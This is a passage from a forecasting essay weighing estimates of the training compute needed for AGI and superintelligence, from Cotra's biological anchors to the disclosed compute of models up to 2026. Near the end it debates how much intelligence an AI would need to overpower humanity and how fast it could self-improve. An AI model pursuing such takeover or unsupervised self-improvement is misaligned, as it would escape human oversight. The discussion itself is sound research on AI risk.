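Even after that increase, she put only 5 percent on the lifetime anchor. If that anchor were right, there was a fair chance that a company could have trained transformative AI in 2019 with less than AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Several companies could afford that, but none had trained transformative AI. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10^27, which moved the median to 10^28.

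The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of every animal that has lived since neurons appeared some 600 million years ago. Most of those animals were tiny. Cotra assumed that a typical moment had 10^21 creatures like nematode worms, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period of about 10^16 seconds. The estimate deliberately assumes a wasteful way to build AI, because natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need and luck often decided which animals survived. By the same arithmetic, AlphaStar's training used as much computation as evolution used in a hundredth of a second, yet it produced an expert StarCraft player.

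The genome anchor lies between these extremes. Evolution searched through genomes, which hold about 750 megabytes, so perhaps a network needs to learn only about as many parameters over long horizons as the genome has bytes. Cotra doubted this because the same reasoning implies that an AI that learns new video games would have cost under $3 million, yet researchers had tried to build one without success.

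### How much of human work counts

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the forecast for Open Philanthropy with a stricter target, AI that can readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He took his probabilities for the requirement from Cotra, so his figure does not independently support hers.

Davidson also estimated the training compute for less capable systems. He guessed that 10^32 FLOP would be enough for AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. That is 10,000 times less than his estimate for AGI, though he thought any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible. His evidence supports gaps of different sizes. GPT-3 had about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the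 gap, which would make it nearly 100,000. Differences in brain size among people suggest a gap of only about 100. If a fifth of tasks need horizons of ten seconds and the rest need horizons of a month, the gap is more than 100,000.

Davidson's figures are in effective compute, so the raw FLOP required falls as algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, puts algorithmic improvement since 2020 at about threefold a year, much faster than either forecaster assumed. Six years at that rate would reduce a requirement of 10^36 FLOP to about 10^33, which is still tens of millions of times GPT-4's training compute.

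### Writing that passes for human

One objection to all these anchors is that they are hard to test, because they predict when AI will match people but give few predictions about the stages before that. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, instead proposed a method based on the scaling law for language models. It starts from the idea behind Turing's imitation game that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model must be at least as competent as the person.

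Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token is slightly more likely to come from one than from the other. A perfect judge adds up this evidence and stops when the odds reach ten to one. The average evidence per token equals the avoidable part of the model's prediction error, which is the part that falls as training compute rises. Human judges are slower by some factor s, so

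tokens before detection ≈ s × ln 10 / avoidable error.

In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) used this approach to estimate that AGI would need 4 × 10^34 FLOP of training compute. The scaling law that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla in 2022 gives an avoidable error of 1070 × C^(−0.154), or about 0.14 for GPT-4. With s = 10, GPT-4 could pass as human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. Liu took a 4,000-word scientific paper as the mark of AGI, which is 27 times as long, so the avoidable error has to be 27 times smaller. Because the exponent is small, that takes 27^(1/0.154), or about 2 × 10^9, times GPT-4's compute. Liu priced this at 200 years of world economic output and concluded that the first AGI would not be simply a larger GPT.

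The result is very close to Cotra's middle case, but this is probably a coincidence, because small changes to the inputs change the result greatly. Liu estimated s from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60 to 70 percent of the time, which suggests that s is between 5 and 14. Across that range, the compute requirement varies by a factor of about 800. Staff at Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, had guessed that s was about 53, which would reduce Liu's requirement by a factor of about 50,000, to around 10^30 FLOP.

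The method also gives only an upper bound, as Barnett and Besiroglu stress. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make. Similarly, an AI could do excellent research but fail the formula's test because any reader would recognise its style as a machine's.

### A brain-like algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes accepts that language models might need absurd amounts of compute to reach AGI, but he thinks they are the wrong kind of system to base an estimate on. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm much closer to the one in the human cortex, which nobody yet understands. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the same basic design, unmodified, learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the units work, but none has led to a simulation with practical uses,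 so he infers that something important remains to be discovered.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he had worked out what this would mean for compute. He asked readers to suppose that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand, and that researchers will eventually find. He said he didn't exactly believe all of this, but if it is true, he saw a better than one-in-four chance that training AGI from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

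On those assumptions, most of Cotra's reasons for raising the lifetime figure disappear. An algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain does. Companies that could afford the training run had not done it because they didn't have the algorithm. Byrnes also accused Cotra of counting the inefficiency of machines twice. On the chips of the time, 10^15 FLOP per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts, so a machine that matches the brain's activity in FLOP is already 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. Another factor of a thousand would raise its power draw to 200 megawatts.

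The complaint about double counting is fair for hardware, but it doesn't answer Cotra's point that the networks of 2020 needed far more data than people do. Byrnes avoids that point only by assuming a different algorithm. The argument therefore shows how useful such an algorithm would be but gives little reason to think that anyone is close to finding one.

Byrnes also thinks an AI could use less computation than the brain, since it need not simulate the brain's cells to do what they do. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated the brain's computation rate at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, then divided by about 100 to account for such savings, without trying to justify the exact number. He gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as John von Neumann, after a few years of work on its efficiency.

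Running a trained system differs from training it, but the two are closely linked for a brain, which learns while it runs. At Byrnes's reduced rate of at most 10^12 FLOP per second, a 32-year lifetime comes to 10^21 FLOP, about a twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. This fits his claim in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 that training AGI would take roughly one gaming graphics card and a thousand times less compute than developers had spent on language models in 2022.

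His reason for ignoring the scaling curves of language models is that different kinds of network already have different curves. When researchers compared the transformer, the design behind GPT-4, with an older type called the LSTM in 2020, the error of each fell with compute along its own curve. A fundamentally different learning algorithm could have yet another curve, which measurements on transformers would not show.

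Byrnes thinks an algorithm that needs far less compute could exist even though a rich and crowded field has not found it. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but argues that even an idea that looks simple in hindsight can take a very long time to find. He points out that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved when he wrote in June 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He also doubts that language models will find the new algorithm by themselves, and expects them to be only a helpful research tool, like search engines.

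### Whether biology constrains machines at all

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to estimating AGI's compute needs from the computation that a brain or evolution used, because a machine that works differently could need a very different amount. He also expected a change in AI methods too large to treat as steady algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares this to flight. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could by 1920, and a trend in the efficiency of earlier machines would not have predicted that.

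Yudkowsky thinks biology limits AI only loosely. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he guessed that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He also thought human engineers might eventually fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though it could take them a hundred or even a thousand years. Byrnes doubts the first guess because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold what a person knows.

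Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. He values the method for the limits it sets, as the title of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. If brute force on the scale of evolution would probably work, a cleverer method can only reduce the compute AGI needs. Cotra reasoned similarly when she gave a 90 percent chance that evolution's total compute or less would be enough.

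This is a good defence of Cotra's high anchors, but it doesn't help Cannell, because he needs a minimum rather than an upper limit to rule out a sudden leap on existing hardware. Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens Cannell's estimate of 10^24 FLOP more than it weakens Cotra's 10^41. Cannell responds by arguing that evolution and engineers have already arrived at the same design.

Astral Codex Ten instead replies that by 2026 no such change of method had arrived and progress had mostly followed the scaling laws. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find new ones before then. Either way, he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and the retrospective agrees with him on that point.

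### Whether horizon length fits the past

Cannell thinks Cotra's numbers are too high for another reason. Defending his table of brains and networks in 2022, he argued that her model would have predicted that no existing system came close to primate vision, although image networks had already reached that level. He used a summary that gave the three brain-sized estimates as 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP. These are somewhat below Cotra's own medians, so her actual figures would make the mismatch worse.

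He also questioned the concept of horizon length itself, arguing that researchers who study scaling laws would have run into it if it multiplied the compute needed for training. The nearest real phenomenon he could think of was the difficulty of learning from rare rewards, which both brains and modern networks get around by constantly predicting their next inputs. If meta-learning made horizons long, he said, developers could do without it.

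A commenter found the point about vision persuasive but asked to see the calculation. One version uses a mouse brain, at 10^12 FLOP per second. With Cotra's usual ratio of computation to parameters, her formula gives about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train a mouse-sized network even with a horizon of one second, and more than 10^27 with a horizon of an hour. Training VPT, the Minecraft player that Cannell ranks between a cat and a raven, took 5 × 10^22. If he is right about VPT, Cotra's formula overestimates the compute needed by a wide margin. If Shah is right that VPT is well below a cat, VPT may not conflict with the formula. Cotra thought the networks of 2020 were only somewhat more capable than bees, as her framework predicted.

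Vision is also a weak test of horizon length. A network gets feedback immediately after labelling an image, so the horizon is short and Cotra would not have multiplied her compute estimate by much. Success at vision shows that she may have overestimated how many examples a large network needs, but it is weak evidence about skills such as managing a project for a year, which no network could do in 2022.

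### Where the spread comes from

The 2 × 10^35 FLOP in Cotra's middle case is 200 trillion times Byrnes's 10^21, mostly because she allows the AI 20 billion human lifetimes of experience where he allows one. Her horizon of 8.8 hours accounts for a factor of 32,000 of the difference in experience, and the number of data points accounts for the rest. Her network also performs 10,000 times as many operations per second as his.

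How much training experience an estimate allows for depends on the learning algorithm it assumes. Cotra extrapolated from networks that learned slowly, while Byrnes starts from a person, who learns fast. Neither had a brain-sized artificial network to check their estimate against.

Within each method, the compute estimate depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Davidson's requirement is 10,000 times as high for all cognitive work as for a fifth of it, and Liu's is two billion times as high for 4,000 words as for 150. The definition doesn't explain why Byrnes disagrees with the others, since his is the most demanding and his estimate is the lowest. His AGI has to match von Neumann at science, or start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help.

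Cannell's dense-arithmetic figure for the brain, 10^16 operations per second, is the same as Cotra's figure for her network. His total is ten billion times smaller than her middle case because he multiplies by one lifetime. Unlike Byrnes, he doesn't assume an undiscovered algorithm, so his estimate depends on networks of roughly the existing kind learning from far less experience than Cotra's formula requires. Cotra estimates that GPT-3 had read about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, which is much closer to one lifetime than to 20 billion, but GPT-3 was also about a thousand times smaller than a brain and much less capable than a person.

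## What models trained since GPT-4 show about the requirement

Three and a half years of new models provide a partial test of the compute claim. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 used, and another 22 that might have reached that level. Cannell expected a little more compute or efficiency to bring AI from GPT-4's level to human level, and developers have since tried both. Some used twenty or forty times as much compute as GPT-4, and others used about the same amount with better methods.

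### What developers spent

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, except for one row that comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
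|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Inferred from hardware and length of run |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Inferred from benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Calculated from disclosed size and data |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Inferred from hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Inferred from remarks about cost |
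| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Inferred, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Inferred |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^25 | Inferred (median estimate) |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10^26 | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | Inferred |

Some of these estimates are very rough. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI interprets as between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 mostly on the likely size of a smaller related model.

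Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, attributes the reversal to two temporary causes: companies lacked the chips for a much larger run, and they had found ways to improve their models with less compute. Many people were also disappointed by GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Post-training a model to reason at length gave comparable gains, for a time, with a tiny fraction of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, doing this to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much of the compute OpenAI needed for experiments.

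xAI, the developer of Grok, kept scaling. Grok 4 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-5, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks xAI tried to get there by brute force. In 2025, then, better methods could make up for a tenfold difference in training compute.

### What Anthropic disclosed

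In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models, which is their prediction error before post-training (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had done the same two weeks earlier and proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

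Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that this total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a short forum post about the disclosure. The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may well be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of large training runs, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the statement covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable model.

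Nesov previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks they took about half as many chips as he assumed, and that Anthropic probably trained them with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Most chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so two runs that cost the same can differ twofold in FLOP. McCandlish said people often overestimate the compute behind Claude. If outsiders make the same mistake about OpenAI, the figure for GPT-6 Astra could also be too high.

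Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capability. A fuller account in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds the post's forecast that even if a developer puts no limit on its pace of research, it might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, the top of Cannell's range for human-level AI.

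However, Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating artificial training data. The compute total for a single training run leaves out much of this, and the lifetime estimate similarly leaves out evolution and culture.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency compares the computation that old and new methods need for the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how an AI company might measure it, using made-up numbers. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It then consults the scaling curve for its 2025 methods and finds that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The gain in efficiency is

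10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3.

Estimates of the real rate depend on what counts as the same result. For pretraining, Epoch AI estimates that the compute required falls about threefold a year. The rate is higher if the new model has to match the old one's performance on tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. The researchers built the scale without assuming how performance depends on compute. They then used data on training compute to separate gains due to larger runs from gains due to better software. Epoch AI found that, on this measure, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Better post-training probably explains part of the difference, since it also raises test scores. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold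 gains a year.

Even at the lowest of these rates, "GPT-4-level compute" means little without a date for the algorithms. At threefold a year, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3^4 = 81 in four years. GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then achieve what would take 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP with GPT-4's own methods, and matching GPT-4 would take only 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At sixfold a year, the factor after four years is 1,296.

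Suppose a developer had trained the first AGI in September 2026 with 10^26 FLOP. That would be about five times GPT-4's total in raw FLOP, just inside Cannell's range. In effective compute relative to GPT-4's release, it would be 200 to 2,500 times GPT-4's total, depending on which of Epoch AI's two rates is right. Cannell could fairly say that he got the size of the run right, but not that GPT-4 had been only a little short of AGI.

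### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers disagree about how much of this progress would remain if training runs stopped growing. Many improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. Davidson gives the example of a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. In his invented figures, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If researchers discover such a method and companies then make their runs much larger, anyone who measures the gain afterward will attribute all of it to the method, even though part of it came from the extra compute.

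Some researchers have concluded that standard estimates overstate what better algorithms could achieve on fixed hardware. Davidson agrees that they do but thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. To remove the bias, a company would train a model with its 2026 methods on the amount of compute it used in 2025, then compare the result with the old scaling curve. In his example, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a new model trained on 10^25, so the estimated gain falls from 3.3 times to 2.5 times. These figures are illustrative, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

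The bias could be larger in estimates that compare models several years apart. It also makes matching GPT-4 with 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP more doubtful than the calculation for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because scale-dependent methods would help less in the smaller run. The larger run is big enough to benefit from many of these methods, although a gain measured on a run forty times its size might still exaggerate the benefit.

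### More capability from the same pretraining

Some capability gains did not need a larger pretraining run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279. Their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability scale rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, according to 机器之心. Epoch AI estimates that 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet used nearly equal amounts of compute, each less than twice GPT-4's total.

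OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's scale, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored only 137. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. But o1 and o3 also compute for longer when answering, so part of the gain comes from inference rather than training. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to infer these models' training compute from their scores.

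Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that its pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. From GPT-5.3 on, pretraining improved rapidly again.

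That recent improvement is hard to translate into capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the trend. Either way, an efficiency factor based on loss may be a poor guide to the compute that AGI needs.

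### Matching people on a broad range of tests

OpenAI has come closest to declaring that AGI has been reached. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This differs from matching a capable person across a broad range of cognitive abilities, although a system that met one threshold would probably go a long way towards meeting the other.

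OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of environments that people can solve. Astra scored lower, 72.6 percent, on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. The ARC-AGI-3 result seems to depend on the test setup. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent with the standard one.

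Independent rankings put Astra among the best models without a clear lead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places it level with GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index and five points below Fable 5.1. These indexes compare models with one another and don't show what score would match a capable person. The tests also consist of separate tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can learn a job over several months as a new employee does.

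Even if Astra passes a broad test, the result would neither confirm nor refute the compute claim. It wouldn't confirm the claim because Astra's estimated training compute is 45 times GPT-4's and nine times the top of Cannell's range. It wouldn't refute the claim because the first model to reach human level may have used more compute than necessary.

The models closer to GPT-4 in training compute are better evidence. If Astra marks the onset of AGI, GPT-5 fell short of AGI with a little over twice GPT-4's compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably used less compute than GPT-5, scores almost 40 points below Anthropic's best released model on the company's own scale. That gap is far larger than the one between GPT-4o and o3.

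The strongest candidate may be Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 67 points on an index of coding ability and rates Opus 5 about the same. If Opus 5 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Nesov thinks it might have, it matched Astra with at most about a ninth of the compute. That would suggest that a training run with less than five times GPT-4's compute can now produce a model that competes with the largest in the world at coding. Coding is only one kind of cognitive work, so this doesn't make Opus 5 an AGI.

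### Replacing the best AI researchers

A stricter threshold is the ability to take over the work of the best AI researchers. This threshold matters for an intelligence explosion because an AI that met it could improve its successors without human help. No released model has been shown to meet it, whatever its training compute.

Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.6 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the model could not easily automate even its entry-level researchers' jobs. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had already reached the ceiling of most tests of autonomous work. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing,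 and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been more capable than Anthropic thought, but replacing entry-level staff would still be much easier than replacing the best researchers.

Larger models have also fallen short. *Turning compute into intelligence*, published by an investment firm's Air Street Press, quotes an Anthropic employee who thought Mythos had better research taste (judgment about what to try next) than any earlier model. But the employee also said it was "not as good as your average researcher", perhaps by Anthropic's standards. Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both are informal judgments by people at the companies that built the models, who have little reason to understate what the models can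 do.

Closing the remaining gap might not require a larger pretraining run. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. They give no measurements to support this and say it is unclear how much further post-training can go without better pretraining. If they are right, most of the additional compute would go into post-training, which still counts towards the requirement.

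These results also give some reason to doubt the highest forecasts. Cotra and Davidson stated their requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so Astra's total must be converted for comparison. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At six times a year, it is equivalent to about 4 × 10^31. Cotra's middle case of 3 × 10^34 is about 700 times the larger figure. Davidson's guess for AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, 10^32, is more than twice the larger figure. If models of Astra's size soon replace top researchers, these estimates were too high. No model has done so yet, which fits both their forecasts and the view that a little more progress will be enough.

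### Cannell's predictions about hardware

Cannell made two related claims that are easier to check. He thought that recent progress in AI had come almost entirely from hardware, and that training runs of 10^27 FLOP would not be feasible soon.

The first claim has held up badly. Estimated training compute grew 45-fold in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, or about threefold a year. Algorithms improved at least as fast, by Epoch AI's estimates. Effective compute grew by the product of the two rates, and better algorithms account for between half and about three fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 or 80 percent for algorithms' share of overall progress.

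The timing of recent gains also suggests that software matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. Since 2010, training compute for notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year, according to Our World in Data. If algorithms also improved threefold a year over that period, software was responsible for about two fifths of the growth in effective compute. Hardware contributed more than software before GPT-4, but software still contributed a large share.

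Cannell could reply that better algorithms depend on hardware. Josh You told Transformer that companies devote a lot of their total compute to experiments that compare training methods, and Kaplan's remark about the importance of compute supports this point. This is a reasonable defence of the view that AI progress needs many chips, but it does not show that algorithms contributed little, because a method discovered with a great deal of compute can still reduce the compute that every later run needs.

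The prediction about 10^27 FLOP was much more accurate. In 2025, Josh You estimated that a training run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of that year, but it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. He said that using about half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", and he expected no pretraining run of that size until 2027.

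Astra came close before then. Its estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is 6 percent below the mark, so the true figure could easily be on either side. Mythos may have passed the mark earlier. An estimate published with *My picture of the present in AI* put it at about 10^27 FLOP, based on the power a company could devote to one run. A supply of 300 megawatts could run about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. Three months at 40 percent of that speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's later disclosure suggests this estimate is too high, but does not settle whether Mythos passed the mark.

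Cannell was therefore right for about three years, which is a fair reading of "soon". Runs of this size are now feasible. Anthropic has delayed its next large pretraining run until January 2027, and Nesov expects it to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

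## Whether superintelligence needs far more training compute

The second half of Cannell's compute claim is that superintelligence will need far more training compute than human-level AI. The larger runs that developers plan for 2027 are relevant to this claim. Whether he is right depends mainly on whom an AI has to beat to count as superintelligent and whether many copies of one trained model count as a single intelligence.

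### Three meanings of superintelligence

The lowest standard for superintelligence is an AI that is better than the best individual at every intellectual task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used this standard in an argument with Cannell in 2023. He expected AI to get from human level to superintelligence in weeks rather than years, even if the brain is as efficient as Cannell believes.

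*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard: a superintelligence must outperform a large organisation. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. By this standard, a superintelligence would reliably do better than that group in a tenth of the time or less.

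Cannell's standard is higher still, because his superintelligence has to be stronger than all of humanity. He supposed that the best AGI design would need about ten GPUs and ten kilowatts to match one human brain, and that an AI able to overpower humanity would have to match ten billion. That comes to 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, at least 20 times the power he says the world produces. He chose such a high number partly because humanity would have its own computers and AI systems to defend itself.

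One critic thought the figure at least 100,000 times too high. The critic argued that the equivalent of ten million people would probably be enough to win, and that a well-designed system could manage with far less because people coordinate badly across a global economy. Another pointed out that most human brains are used for stacking shelves, driving or relaxing, and that on many important tasks no number of average people can replace an expert. Cannell agreed that an AI could probably take over the world with less intelligence than humanity's total, but he was arguing against the scenario in which an AI leaps past humanity as a whole.

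He also said that ten billion was only a label for a point on a graph, and that capability need not grow in proportion to compute. But going from ten billion brains to 100 billion GPUs assumes that it does. Those GPUs would also be used to run the superintelligence, whereas the claim is about the compute needed to train it. The two amounts of compute can be very different if a single training run produces the mind that all the GPUs then run.

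The reasoning behind "far more" is clearest in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, where Cannell writes the limit on an AI's intelligence as a product:

intelligence = intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules.

An AI's intelligence is limited by its energy supply multiplied by FLOP per joule and intelligence per FLOP. It is also limited by its budget multiplied by FLOP per dollar and intelligence per FLOP, and the lower of the two limits applies. A sudden leap in intelligence therefore requires a sudden increase in at least one of these factors. Cannell argues that hardware is close to the most FLOP per joule it can practically deliver, and that no undiscovered algorithm would raise intelligence per FLOP by many orders of magnitude. That leaves energy and money, which an AI can't multiply overnight.

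### The brain's energy efficiency

If hardware could become a million times more efficient, Cannell's superintelligence would need only 100 megawatts, less power than a leading developer could devote to one training run by 2026. Yudkowsky had claimed that about this much improvement was possible, writing that the brain's computation is around half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow.

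Cannell had argued the opposite in an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*. He thinks the brain is close to the best that any practical ten-watt computer could be, and that chips are approaching the same limit. According to *Brain Efficiency*, this matters for a sudden takeoff because if the brain is near the practical limit, an AI that matches it will have little room left to improve.

The physical limit in this dispute is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules). Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on ten watts, so each operation uses 10^−13 joules, or roughly 600,000 electronvolts. A brain a million times more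 efficient would use less than one electronvolt per operation. Cannell considers that impossible for an ordinary computer, because a reliable bit alone takes about one electronvolt and a synaptic operation involves much more than one bit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputed these energy figures. When a computer erases a bit, it can in principle recover most of the energy that held the bit, and only the 0.02 electronvolts must become heat. Cannell allowed 6,000 electronvolts for the equivalent of multiplying two 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the brain's analogue method, and the physical minimum for a digital circuit is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

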